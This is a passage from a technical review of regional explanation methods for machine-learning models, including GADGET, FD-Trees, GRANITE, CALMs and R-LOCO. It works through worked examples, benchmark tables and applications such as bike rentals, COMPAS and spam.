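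In the correlated version of the three-feature example, *X*₁ is *X*₃ plus a little noise. As a result, nearly all records with a clearly positive *X*₁ have a slope of +3, and nearly all records with a clearly negative *X*₁ have a slope of −3. The global ALE curve for *X*₁ is therefore close to a V, like the function 3|*X*₁|, which fits such data well, while the PD curve is flat.

GADGET can use either the slopes within the intervals or SHAP values as local effects, since both satisfy the axiom. Herbinger and colleagues compared the three versions on the three-feature function with increasing correlation between *X*₁ and *X*₃, repeating each setting 30 times. Up to a correlation of 0.7, every version always split first on *X*₃. At 0.9, with a neural network as the model, the ALE version still did so in every run, the SHAP version in 97% of runs and the PD version in 70%. The other runs wrongly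 split first on *X*₁. With a correctly specified additive model plus the interaction, the PD version made this mistake only once, so the problem comes mainly from flexible models whose predictions are erratic where there is no data.

*X*₁ and *X*₃ usually have the same sign at that correlation, so splitting on the wrong one gives nearly the same groups, but the reader would still learn the wrong condition.

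ALE also has difficulties with abrupt changes. A neural network turns the jump at *X*₃ = 0 into a short, steep slope, so records near the jump still have very different slopes even after the correct split. If the slopes near the split point vary at least twice as much as those in the rest of the region, GADGET replaces them with random values that resemble the rest. Some of the reported reduction in heterogeneity may come from this replacement.

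### Interactions among several features

SHAP divides an interaction equally among the features involved, so each feature receives half of a two-way interaction and a third of a three-way one. Because heterogeneity is a squared distance, these shares shrink to a quarter and a ninth, and the search may miss interactions among many features. Recomputing the SHAP values within each new region helps, because a three-way interaction becomes a two-way one once the region fixes the third feature. However, recomputing takes much more computation.

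Herbinger and colleagues tested this with a function in which the slope of *X*₁ has five possible values. *X*₃ determines which of two other features the slope also depends on, and in one branch the slope depends on a fourth feature as well. The table gives their results for a boosted-tree model over 30 runs.

| Version of GADGET | Runs with the correct second-level splits | Median number of regions (five are correct) |
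|---|---|---|
| PD | 90% | 5 |
| ALE | 93% | 7 |
| SHAP, recomputed in each region | 87% | 5 |
| SHAP, computed once | 10% | 2 |

The ALE version found the right splits but often kept splitting, and for a random forest the median number of regions rose to nine. Tree-based models have step-shaped outputs, so the differences across short intervals are probably noisy. No version is best in every case. ALE is safer for correlated features, and PD gives fewer unnecessary regions when the features are close to independent.

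### Bike rentals, reoffending and spam

Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest on ten features to predict hourly bike rentals, and used ALE because season and temperature are correlated. PINT flagged only the hour and the working day. A single split on the working day removed 88% of the heterogeneity of these two features. When they also allowed splits on temperature, GADGET split the working days by temperature, which reduced the heterogeneity of the hour by a further 15%. The heterogeneity of temperature hardly changed. A feature can thus be useful for splitting even if its own curve needs no regions, and a filter based only on each feature's own heterogeneity will miss it.

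One of the ten features was the number of casual riders, which is part of the total the forest predicts. Casual riders are the most likely to respond to the weather, so including their number as a feature may be why temperature seemed to matter so little.

The second application concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Herbinger and colleagues could not query the system, so they trained a support vector machine to predict whether COMPAS rated a defendant high-risk. The data covered 3,373 African-American and white defendants and five features: age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender. On the global curves, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American than for white defendants, and slightly higher for women than for men.

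GADGET split first on age, at about 32, and then on the number of prior crimes. These splits produced four regions and removed 86% of the heterogeneity. The differences by ethnicity and gender remained small for older defendants with few prior crimes and younger defendants with many, but were larger for older defendants with many prior crimes and younger defendants with few. The global average combined these groups, which made the model look more even-handed than it is for some defendants.

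Herbinger and colleagues say only that the model may have learned a bias. Their result shows how the support vector machine's predictions depend on ethnicity when the other four features are equal, but COMPAS uses information beyond these five features. The regions also mainly reflect the strong interaction between age and prior crimes. An auditor could look for where ethnicity matters most by making it the only feature in *S*.

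In the third application, a random forest classified 4,601 emails as spam or not from 57 features. Herbinger and colleagues first dropped the 27 features whose ICE curves all had nearly the same shape, and PINT then reduced the remaining 30 to 12. GADGET found five regions that removed 67% of the heterogeneity of those 12 features. The result is much easier to read than 57 plots, but a third of the heterogeneity remains, and 12 features in five regions can still produce up to 60 curves.

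### A separate partition for each feature

With a single set of regions, every split applies to all features. If the data are split by working day because the effect of the hour depends on it, humidity also gets two curves, even if its effect is the same on all days. The related methods FD-Trees and GRANITE work this way. REPID and Effector, the software package from Gkolemis and colleagues, split the data separately for each feature, so humidity can keep one curve.

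Separate partitions can describe the same interaction. In the three-feature example, the tree for *X*₁ splits on *X*₃ and the tree for *X*₃ splits on *X*₁, so adding up the resulting curves counts the interaction twice. This error lowered VINE's score in the Information Ceiling. To guard against it, Effector accepts a split only if it raises the share of the model's variance that the curves reproduce by at least one percentage point.

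For the bike network, the first split, of the hour curve, added 18.7 points. It also reduced how far single-hour effects typically deviated from their average curve, from 96 rentals to 55. Splitting the working-day curve would have added 5.5 points on its own, but after the hour split it would have reduced the total by 4.5 points, so Effector rejected it. Lower heterogeneity is therefore not enough to justify a split when the reader intends to combine the curves.

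The search takes little time. For 10,000 records and five features, Effector needed 0.27 seconds to compute the PD curves. Finding the regions took about one more millisecond because the search reuses existing predictions. SHAP values take 10 to 100 times as long to compute. This speed makes it practical to try several settings and see whether the regions change.

### Regional curves as the model

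If a few regional curves reproduce most of a black box, they may be able to replace it. Gkolemis, Tzerefos and colleagues (2023), in *Regionally Additive Models*, propose a model of this kind:

$$f(x)=c+\sum_{j}\sum_{t} f_{jt}(x_j)\,\mathbf 1\big[x_{-j}\in A_{jt}\big].$$

Each feature *j* has one curve for each of its regions *A*ⱼₜ, and the prediction is the sum of the curves that apply. In training, a neural network first learns the data, a tree search then finds regions where the network is close to additive, and a standard algorithm finally fits the curves to the real outcomes. The network is used only to find the regions. Its slopes are computed just once, and the search then takes time proportional to the number of records and the square of the number of features.

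The table gives the typical errors on unseen data. In the last row, the regional model also contains pair terms.

| Model | Hourly bike rentals | California house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 70 rentals | $58,000 |
| One curve per feature | 132 rentals | $90,000 |
| Regional curves | 101 rentals | $83,000 |
| One curve per feature, plus pair terms | 80 rentals | $85,000 |
| Regional curves, plus pair terms | 74 rentals | $81,000 |

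For bike rentals, adding one curve for the hour on working days closed half of the gap between the additive model and the network. Pair terms did better than regional curves for bike rentals but slightly worse for house prices. In both cases, combining pair terms and regional curves gave the best readable model.

Two datasets are too few for a general conclusion, but a successor has been tested on 24. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces conditionally additive local models, or CALMs, which have the same form but keep only splits that add explained variance, as Effector does. CALMs were more accurate than a standard additive model on 11 datasets and about level on the other 13. They were more accurate than a model with pair terms on one dataset, level on 12 and less accurate on 11. They typically closed about a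 third of the gap between the additive model and boosted trees.

The gain in accuracy required about eight extra curves on average, while the model with pair terms used 14 or 15 heat maps. CALMs therefore suit users willing to give up some accuracy for plots that are easier to read. But they cannot find an interaction that the first black box missed.

With 11 features and at most two successive splits, separate partitions and a shared one both produce at most 44 curves. The shared partition combines them into four additive models, one for each region. Separate partitions allow up to 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, combinations, because each feature's curve depends on its own partition. The model is therefore more flexible, but the reader has to look up the right region for every feature.

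It also makes the effect of a change harder to read. In a CALM for bike rentals, temperature has one curve for hours up to 6 a.m. and another from 7 a.m. onward. Changing the hour from 6 to 7 moves the prediction along the hour curve and switches the temperature curve. This switch and a similar one for the year add between 36 and 334 rentals that the hour curve does not show. The plots mark such points with a dotted line and an arrow showing the direction of the jump. No curve switches between 8 and 10 a.m., so the hour curve gives the exact change, a fall of 353 rentals on a working day.

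To test whether the regions are stable, the 2026 study also retrained the model on five overlapping subsets of each dataset. All five runs produced the same tree structure for 71% of the 376 features, and when the same split recurred, its threshold usually changed very little. The 71% includes features that no run split, and the algorithm only considers splitting the more heterogeneous half of the features, so agreement is probably lower among the features that do need regions.

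### A linear formula in each box

GLEAMS, the method of Visani and colleagues, fits a linear model in every region, so a single partition provides both local explanations and global importance scores. It queries the black box at points spread evenly over the input space and splits this space into boxes. It stops splitting a box once the box's linear model explains 95% of the variance in the black box's output, or when too few points remain. A user can then look up the formula for any new instance and the limits of the box in which it applies.

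Two boxes are enough for the three-feature function. But GLEAMS has to split wherever the model curves, even if no features interact. Suppose the output is the square of one feature. GADGET would make no split, because all the ICE curves are identical. GLEAMS would never reach its 95% target in the box that contains the minimum at zero. However narrow that box is, a straight line accounts for at most 15/16 of the variance in it, or about 94%, so GLEAMS would keep splitting until it ran out of points. An absolute limit on the error would avoid this.

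Visani and colleagues compared GLEAMS with other methods by checking whether the features with the largest attributions also mattered most to the predictions. The scores below are rank correlations for neural networks, computed within the boxes that GLEAMS found.

| Data | LIME | SHAP | GLEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| House sales | 0.63 | 0.82 | −0.19 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

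GLEAMS did well only on the wine data. Visani and colleagues attribute its weaker results elsewhere to the larger number of features, which makes the model's surface more complex, and expect more sample points to help. But the number of points needed to cover a space evenly grows very quickly as features are added. Many of these points also represent unrealistic inputs, so GLEAMS may use some of its regions to describe behaviour that never occurs in practice. It also requires all features to be continuous, so it could not split on "working day" without modification.

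### Diagonal borders and missed first splits

All these methods split on one feature at a time, at a threshold. Suppose the slope of *X*₁ is +3 if *X*₂ + *X*₃ is positive and −3 otherwise, with all three features spread evenly between −1 and 1. A diagonal border at *X*₂ + *X*₃ = 0 would remove all the heterogeneity, but the best single split lowers it only from 3 to 2.25, and a greedy search with four regions still leaves about 1.2. More splits approximate the diagonal with a staircase, so the reader sees a list of boxes instead of the simple rule. An analyst who suspects such a rule can add *X*₂ + *X*₃ as a feature to split on.

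A greedy search can also fail at the first step, as in the earlier case of a slope that depends on whether two other features have the same sign. The theorem still holds, because two successive splits at zero would remove all the heterogeneity. But the first split alone brings no improvement, so a stopping rule that requires one ends the search without splitting. The remaining heterogeneity is then high, which at least shows that one curve is not enough. Looking two splits ahead would solve this case but would require testing many more combinations.

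*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) describes a region by a formula with adjustable parameters. Instead of splitting the feature space step by step, it optimises all the parameters together, including which features the formula uses. The aim is for inputs inside the region to produce outputs in a certain range and for inputs outside it not to. Like an anchor, such a region groups inputs with similar predictions, rather than inputs for which features have a consistent effect.

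## Do explanation methods agree more within a region?

Different explanation methods can rank the features of the same model differently, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict hourly bike rentals and scored its ten features in three ways. The working-day feature ranked second by permutation importance and fourth by SHAP values, but its partial dependence curve gave it no importance. Researchers have no correct ranking to check these results against. According to Srinivas, in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, the field has not agreed on a definition of feature attribution or on a standard way to evaluate it.

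### How each method treats an interaction

Laberge and colleagues first put the three methods on the same scale. PD importance is the variance of a feature's PD curve, and SHAP importance is the average squared SHAP value. For permutation importance, they replace a record's value for the feature with the values from many other records and average the resulting predictions. They then take the mean squared difference between this average and the original prediction, which doesn't require true outcomes. In the three-feature example, this version gives *X*₁ a score of 3, half of what ordinary permutation importance gives.

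The functional decomposition then shows where the methods differ. For one record *x*, the scores of feature *j* are

$$\text{PD: } f_j(x_j),\qquad \text{SHAP: } \sum_{S\ni j}\frac{f_S(x)}{|S|},\qquad \text{permutation: } \sum_{S\ni j} f_S(x),$$

where the sums run over all terms that involve feature *j*, and a feature's importance is the average square of its scores. PD ignores interactions. SHAP divides each interaction equally among its features, and permutation importance gives every feature involved the whole of it. If the model has no interactions, all three scores reduce to *fⱼ*. A disagreement between them therefore proves that the model has interactions.

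Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with five independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model

$$h(x)=\begin{cases}x_0 & \text{if } x_1\ge 0,\\ x_2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The exact scores are as follows.

| Feature | PD | SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₀ | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.167 |
| *x*₁ | 0 | 0.042 | 0.167 |
| *x*₂ | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.167 |
| *x*₃ and *x*₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

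The feature *x*₁ acts only as a switch between formulas. It is as unimportant as the two unused features by PD importance, but as important as *x*₀ and *x*₂ by permutation importance. Both scores are defensible because changing *x*₁ has no effect on the average prediction, but shuffling it sends half of all records to the wrong formula.

On each side of *x*₁ = 0, the model depends on a single feature and the methods no longer disagree. Among records with positive *x*₁, all three methods give *x*₀ a score of 0.333 and every other feature a score of 0.

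### FD-Trees

Functional decomposition trees, or FD-Trees, search for such regions by recursive partitioning. At each step, the algorithm picks the split that most reduces the model's lack of additivity. Laberge and colleagues use this name for any measure that meets three conditions:

- It is zero if the model is additive throughout the region.
- For independent features, it is a weighted sum of the variances of the interactions.
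- A feature that takes part in no interaction does not affect it, unless that feature is correlated with others that do.

One such measure is the cost of exclusion, which is the mean squared error of the additive summary built from the PD curves of a region *A*:

$$L(A)=\mathbb E_{x\in A}\Big[\Big(f(x)-f_0-\sum_j f_j(x_j)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The program computes *f*₀ and the curves *fⱼ* from the records in *A* only. Another option is to minimise the disagreement itself, the squared distance between two methods' scores, summed over all features. These measures differ in how heavily they penalise interactions among many features. The weights below apply to independent features.

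| Measure | Weight of a two-way interaction | Weight of a three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of exclusion | 1 | 1 |
| PD against SHAP | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| SHAP against permutation | 1/2 | 4/3 |
| PD against permutation | 2 | 3 |

The PD version of GADGET has the same weights as the last row, and Laberge and colleagues prove that it is a special case of an FD-Tree.

In the switch model, the cost of exclusion is 0.167 before any split. Splitting at *x*₀ = 0 lowers it to 0.104, and splitting at *x*₁ = 0 removes it. Working from a sample, the algorithm chose *x*₁ = 0.02, which lowers it to 0.007.

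All features and all three methods share a single tree. Before the search, the program takes every pair of records, replaces one feature value at a time in the first record with the value from the second, and stores the model's prediction. It can then evaluate any split without calling the model again. The number of stored predictions grows with the square of the number of records, so Laberge and colleagues use a sample of 600. With ten features, this means 3.6 million predictions.

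The tree may need more regions than the model has formulas. In a second test, the outcome was sin(π*x*₂) if *x*₀ and *x*₁ were both positive, and −2*x*₂² + *x*₃ otherwise. The FD-Tree for a neural network trained on this function had three regions, because the area where the second formula applies is L-shaped and a tree has to split it into two boxes.

### Results on six datasets

Laberge and colleagues trained 60 random forests and boosted-tree models on data about income, credit default, bank marketing, bike rentals, California house prices and a simulated robot arm. For each model, they grew FD-Trees with up to one, two or three successive splits, which produce up to two, four or eight regions.

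Almost any division of the data reduces disagreement, because scores tend to shrink in a small region, as SHAP values do in CohEx's cohorts, and the differences between them shrink too. Laberge and colleagues therefore compared FD-Trees with two baselines, random trees and ordinary regression trees. The regression trees make the predictions within each region as similar as possible. FD-Trees reduced disagreement significantly more than either baseline. The regression trees produced the smallest scores but not the smallest disagreements, so smaller scores cannot fully explain the reduction in disagreement.

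They also compared three measures for growing the trees: the cost of exclusion, GADGET's PD measure, and the distance between PD and permutation scores. The choice made a significant difference in 7 of 12 tests, and the PD–permutation distance gave the least disagreement in all seven. Laberge (2024) explains in *Trustworthy Additive Explanations of Machine Learning Models through Increased Alignment* that some of these tests compared PD with SHAP on single records. None of the trees used SHAP values to choose splits, so the improvement extends beyond the two methods a tree was built to reconcile.

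Some of the regions are easy to interpret. For income, every FD-Tree for a random forest first separated married from unmarried people. Being older lowered the predicted chance of a high income for married people but not for unmarried ones. For house prices, a tree with two levels of splits divided California by latitude and longitude into four areas, each containing one of Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and San Jose.

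The model's behavior in other regions is puzzling. Laberge and colleagues do not know why, in the credit data, a late payment in August raised the predicted risk of default for clients who paid on time in September but lowered it for clients who were also late in September.

The method worked less well for the robot arm, whose joint angles all interact. Even with eight regions, the methods disagreed in several of them about the importance of one joint. In the marketing data, PD and SHAP still differed widely in some regions, and Laberge and colleagues suggest that it may be safer not to explain the model in those regions.

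The regions also depend on the sample of 600 records. The first split was very stable for income and for bike rentals, where it always separated working days from other days, but it was less stable for the other datasets. Later splits varied even for bike rentals.

### Dependence between features

PD, SHAP and permutation importance, as defined above, all fill in a feature's value without regard to the other features. A second family uses only realistic combinations of values. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) show in *GRANITE* that the two families can disagree even about an additive model if its features depend on each other. GRANITE is a splitting method that can target either source of disagreement, feature interactions or feature dependence.

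Their example is

$$f=3X_1X_2+X_3+2X_4 .$$

*X*₁ follows a standard normal distribution, and *X*₂ and *X*₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. *X*₄ is *X*₃ plus standard normal noise, so it is usually higher when *X*₃ is 1.

PD and permutation importance disagree about *X*₁ because the PD curve averages 3*X*₁ and −3*X*₁ to zero, while the permutation score keeps the full 3*X*₁*X*₂. Splitting on *X*₂ removes the disagreement, since both methods then give 3*X*₁ in one half and −3*X*₁ in the other.

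For *X*₄, the disagreement is between the PD curve and a conditional curve, which averages the predictions for records that actually have a given value of *X*₄. The PD curve is 2*X*₄. Records with a high *X*₄ also tend to have *X*₃ = 1, which raises their predictions further, so the conditional curve is

$$\mathbb E[f\mid X_4=v]=2v+\mathbb E[X_3\mid X_4=v]=2v+\tanh v .$$

At *v* = 1, the PD curve gives 2 and the conditional curve gives 2.76. The PD curve describes how the model uses *X*₄, and the conditional curve describes what someone can predict about the output from *X*₄. Splitting on *X*₃ makes the two curves agree, because *X*₃ no longer varies within a region. The table leaves out constants.

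| Feature and method | All records | *X*₂ = 1 | *X*₃ = 1 | *X*₂ = 1 and *X*₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X*₁, PD | 0 | 3*X*₁ | 0 | 3*X*₁ |
| *X*₁, permutation | 3*X*₁*X*₂ | 3*X*₁ | 3*X*₁*X*₂ | 3*X*₁ |
| *X*₄, PD | 2*X*₄ | 2*X*₄ | 2*X*₄ | 2*X*₄ |
| *X*₄, conditional | 2*X*₄ + tanh *X*₄ | 2*X*₄ + tanh *X*₄ | 2*X*₄ | 2*X*₄ |

Each split solves one problem and leaves the other untouched, so full agreement takes four regions.

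The same thing happens with real data. In a boosted-tree model of hourly bike rentals, whether it was a working day was again the second most important feature by permutation importance, but it had no importance by a conditional version of the same measure. This is because the model relies on the feature, but the day of the week and whether it is a holiday already provide the same information.

Herbinger and colleagues measured how much explanation methods still disagreed on the bike data after each level of splitting. They learned the regions on training data, tested them on separate records, and averaged the results over five runs. The ranges cover boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network.

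| Methods compared | Source of disagreement | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and PD curves | Interactions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Permutation importance and importance of the feature alone | Interactions | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| PD and conditional curves | Dependence | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Permutation and conditional importance | Dependence | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

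One level of splits removes more than half of the disagreement, and three levels remove nearly all of it in most cases. But each row comes from trees grown for that comparison, so the table does not show that one set of regions can remove both kinds of disagreement. The experiment also lacks the random-tree baseline that Laberge and colleagues used, so some of the reduction may come from smaller scores in smaller regions.

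Like GADGET, GRANITE needs many regions when effects change gradually. For the robot arm it returned eight regions, which gives the reader 64 curves instead of 8. Herbinger and colleagues therefore let the user keep interactions between two features and split only to remove interactions among three or more. This reduced the robot arm's regions to four, although its eight features form 28 pairs that a reader might want to inspect. For bike rentals, it left two regions, working and non-working days, each with a heat map of hour and temperature.

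### Does agreement make an explanation true?

Laberge's thesis treats perfect agreement between PD, SHAP and permutation scores as a guarantee that the explanation is faithful. This is correct if the methods agree because the model is additive in a region, since the scores are then the model's own one-feature terms and add up to its predictions there. However, agreement can also be uninformative, as in a region with a single record, where every score is zero. Low disagreement is therefore informative only if the scores in the region are still reasonably large.

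Even faithful regional scores can be incomplete. Within GRANITE's regions for bike rentals, permutation and conditional importance both assign no importance to the working day. A reader who saw only these rankings would wrongly conclude that the feature does not matter, as could happen with the global PD curve. Herbinger and colleagues point out that it matters because it defines the regions. In their four-feature example, *X*₃ adds 1 to the output in two of the four regions and subtracts 1 in the other two, but no regional score includes this difference. Readers therefore need each region's borders and average prediction as well as its scores.

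Methods can also agree because they share an assumption. For the model *X*₃ + 2*X*₄, the PD, SHAP and permutation scores are identical everywhere, however strongly the two features depend on each other. All three methods create their inputs in the same way, so their agreement is not evidence that those inputs are realistic.

Agreement between methods about one model also gives no information about other models. According to *EXAGREE* (2024), a single method can give different attributions for equally accurate models of the same task. In the California data, the interaction between latitude and longitude was about seven times as strong in the boosted trees as in the random forest. Someone who wants to learn about house prices, not just about one model, would have to explain this difference too. GRANITE's definition of disagreement covers only interactions and dependence, so it excludes differences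 between models. It also excludes differences caused by the sample of records used for comparison, which Laberge's thesis treats as a separate problem.

Evidence that a region is useful has to come from outside the explanation methods. Laberge and colleagues give the example of a neural network that predicts the load on a helicopter part from flight data. An FD-Tree split the data by how far forward the pilot had pushed the control stick, and altitude affected the load more when the stick was further forward. This suggested that altitude matters more at high speed, and engineers at the manufacturer, Bell Textron, confirmed that interpretation.

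Disagreement can also be useful, because a gap between importance scores reveals an interaction. Laberge and colleagues therefore recommend that analysts who prefer a global explanation plot all three scores side by side. For the bike data, one such chart shows that the working day mostly changes the effects of other features. The chart does not show which features or how, but readers can use it without learning any regions.

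### Grouping features instead of records

Another way to remove disagreement is to group the features instead of splitting the data. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad (2026) give each group a single score and prove that explanation methods then disagree only because of interactions between groups. These interactions also cause disagreements between the faithfulness metrics that researchers use to choose the best explanation method. Without these interactions, one explanation is optimal by all the metrics.

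In GRANITE's example, the methods agree if the features are grouped into {*X*₁, *X*₂} and {*X*₃, *X*₄}. Every method gives the first group 3*X*₁*X*₂ and the second *X*₃ + 2*X*₄, whereas agreement without grouping would take four regions. Grouping also removes the disagreement due to dependence, because the dependent features are in the same group. But the first group's importance score, 9, does not show that *X*₂ reverses the effect of *X*₁, which is clear from the regional curves. In slides about the method, which they call AGREED, Laberge and Ahmad themselves ask how to interpret a group's contribution.

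Grouping features can also make methods agree trivially. If all features are in one group, every method attributes the whole prediction to that group, and the explanation contains no information about individual features.

Whether it is better to group features or split the data into regions depends on which features interact. Latitude and longitude group naturally because together they give a location, and a single map can show their joint effect without dividing California into four areas. In the bike data, the hour interacts with the working day, the temperature and the year. A grouping with no interactions between groups would have to put all four together, and their joint effect does not fit on one plot. For images, grouping is more practical than splitting, since neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object, while a threshold on the brightness of one pixel rarely defines a meaningful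 set of images. Laberge and Ahmad apply their method to both tables and images.

GRANITE can combine the two approaches by scoring groups of features within regions. Herbinger and colleagues tried this on data from 442 diabetes patients, grouping the features into age and sex, body mass index and blood pressure, and six blood tests. Over all patients, body mass index and blood pressure were together slightly more important than the blood tests. Among patients with a low body mass index, the blood tests were by far the most important group. The split itself partly causes this reversal, because body mass index varies less among these patients and so can affect their predictions less.

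## Can a region explain one prediction better than a local method does?

Splitting methods such as GRANITE use regions to describe a model's general behavior, but in *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel use them to explain single predictions. They argue that Shapley values and LIME often credit features that play no part in the prediction, and that a feature's average importance among similar instances is a better guide. Their method is called R-LOCO, short for Regional Leave Out COvariates (covariates are features).

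### Credit for an unused feature

Their main example has six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

$$f(X)=\begin{cases}X_1+X_2 & \text{if } X_6\le 0,\\ X_3+X_4 & \text{if } X_6>0.\end{cases}$$

For an instance with *X*₁ = 0.5, *X*₂ = 0.2, *X*₃ = 0.8, *X*₄ = 0 and *X*₆ = −0.4, the output is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Changing *X*₃ alone would not affect the output, yet *X*₃ has a Shapley value of 0.2, higher than the 0.15 for *X*₂.

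The reason is that a Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features. If a subset includes *X*₆, the first formula applies and adding *X*₃ changes nothing. If the subset omits *X*₆, the calculation averages over both signs of *X*₆. Half of the resulting inputs then use the second formula, so adding *X*₃ changes the expected output by ½*x*₃. Subsets that omit *X*₆ carry half of the total weight, which gives

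$$\phi_3=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12x_3=\tfrac14x_3,\qquad \phi_1=\tfrac12\,x_1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12x_1=\tfrac34x_1 .$$

Amoukou and Brunel hold that a feature should get no credit if it neither affects the output nor depends statistically on a feature that does. Shapley values break this rule only locally, because the model uses *X*₃ for other instances. When the features are independent, a feature that the model never uses has a Shapley value of zero.

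### Piecewise linear models

The same problem arises for any function that consists of linear formulas on separate boxes. Amoukou and Brunel derive the exact Shapley values for such functions, again with independent features. For a feature *l* that does not define any of the borders between boxes, their theorem simplifies to

$$\phi_l=\big(x_l-\mathbb E[X_l]\big)\sum_k W_k(x)\,a_{l,k},$$

where *a*ₗ,ₖ is the feature's slope in box *k*. The weights *W*ₖ add up to 1, and every box with a non-zero probability has a positive weight. A Shapley value therefore reflects an average of the feature's slopes in all the boxes, including those far from the instance. In the example, the weights are ¾ for the instance's own box and ¼ for the other.

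An important feature can also have a Shapley value of zero. If *X*₁ had a slope of −3 where *X*₆ is positive, its Shapley value at the example instance would be ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = 0, even though raising *X*₁ at that instance would still raise the output by the same amount.

Amoukou and Brunel expect similar problems in neural networks, many of which are also linear within separate regions. Those regions are usually not boxes, so the theorem does not cover them directly. But in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a related result that does apply to neural networks. It concerns methods, including SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline and treat each feature of an additive model separately. Without further assumptions about the model, using these scores to tell whether a small increase in a feature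 raises or lowers the output is no more reliable than guessing. This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be informative for a particular model, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in tests on eight standard datasets.

For LIME, Amoukou and Brunel offer experiments rather than a theorem. On a version of the six-feature function, LIME gave *X*₃ non-zero scores at instances where *X*₆ was negative. On German credit data, halving the kernel width reversed the sign of 20% of LIME's coefficients.

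### How R-LOCO works

R-LOCO builds on leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, a global measure of how much prediction error increases when a model is trained without feature *j* instead of on all features. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) prefer LOCO to global Shapley values because its meaning is plain. With squared error, a global Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores over all smaller models, and most of those models predict badly.

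R-LOCO turns this into an explanation for one instance:

1. Train one model *f̂* on all features, and one model *f̂*₋ⱼ without each feature *j*. The target *y* can be the black box's prediction or the real outcome.
2. For each record, calculate how much the squared error grows without each feature: $\Delta_j=\big(y-\hat f_{-j}(x)\big)^2-\big(y-\hat f(x)\big)^2$.
3. Cluster the records by their vectors (Δ₁, …, Δₚ), so that each cluster contains records for which the same features matter.
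4. Average the vectors in each cluster. Assign a new instance to the cluster whose records have the closest feature values, and report that cluster's averages as the explanation.

With perfect models and perfect clusters, the example instance gets these scores:

| Feature | Value | Shapley value | R-LOCO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.33 |
| *X*₂ | 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.33 |
| *X*₃ | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0 |
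| *X*₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *X*₆ | −0.4 | −0.025 | 0.33 |

R-LOCO correctly gives *X*₃ no credit. But its scores are the same for every instance with negative *X*₆, even one where *X*₁ is 0.9 and *X*₂ is almost zero. The scores are also never negative in this example, so they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. An applicant who was refused a loan could learn that income matters for people like her, but not whether her own income counted against her.

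The instance's own vector already has Δ₃ = 0, since a perfect model without *X*₃ makes the same prediction, so averaging isn't needed to remove *X*₃ here. Averaging helps in practice because trained models have errors, which make the scores of a single record noisy.

Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one linear region, the scores of features that do not define the region's borders depend only on that region's formula. The proof does not cover *X*₆, which defines the border. At an instance with negative *X*₆, the score of *X*₆ is ¼(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄)², which depends on both formulas. This is reasonable, because *X*₆ determines which formula applies.

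If a cluster includes records from another region, the error grows in proportion to their share. If they made up 10% of the cluster, *X*₃ would score 0.03 and *X*₁ would score 0.30, so the ranking would still be correct.

### Tests with known answers

Amoukou and Brunel tested the methods on three functions whose active features they knew. The first is the six-feature function. The second has curved terms, such as *X*₂², and also switches between two formulas. The third has products of features and two switches, which create four regions. If *k* features are active for an instance, the score is the share of those features that a method ranks in its top *k*. The ranking leaves out the switching features. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

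| Method | Linear terms | Curved terms | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO with regions from a tree | 90% | 73% | 50% |
| R-LOCO with clusters of feature values | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LOCO (global) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

R-LOCO scored well above both local methods, but the reported scores for Shapley values are surprisingly low. On the first function, choosing two of the five candidate features at random would score 40%. Exact Shapley values should score about 80% by the formulas above, because they give the active features three times the weight of the inactive ones. On the second function, the active features again have three times the weight, yet the reported score is 30%, below the 33% for a random choice. The reported figures therefore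 understate what exact Shapley values can do. With exact values, R-LOCO would still lead on the first function, but by about 17 points instead of 56.

The tree variant produces regions with readable conditions, but it was less accurate on all three functions and did no better than the global ranking on the third. Readable regions need not be less accurate, since all the true regions have short descriptions, such as "*X*₆ is positive", and R-LOCO scored between 94% and 100% with them. The tree search apparently failed to find these regions. However, a tree fitted to R-LOCO's finished clusters for the first function did split first at *X*₆ = 0, so it may be better to cluster first and describe the clusters afterwards.

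All three functions suit R-LOCO because they switch abruptly between formulas, but they would also suit a much simpler method, which is to vary one feature at a time and see whether the prediction changes. At the example instance, the ICE curve for *X*₃ is flat, while the curves for *X*₁ and *X*₂ are not. In all three functions, every inactive feature has a flat ICE curve and almost no active feature does, so a few queries per feature would identify the active features almost perfectly. Amoukou and Brunel did not include this method in their comparison. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly for the same reason, and point out that a user must first decide exactly what to find out.

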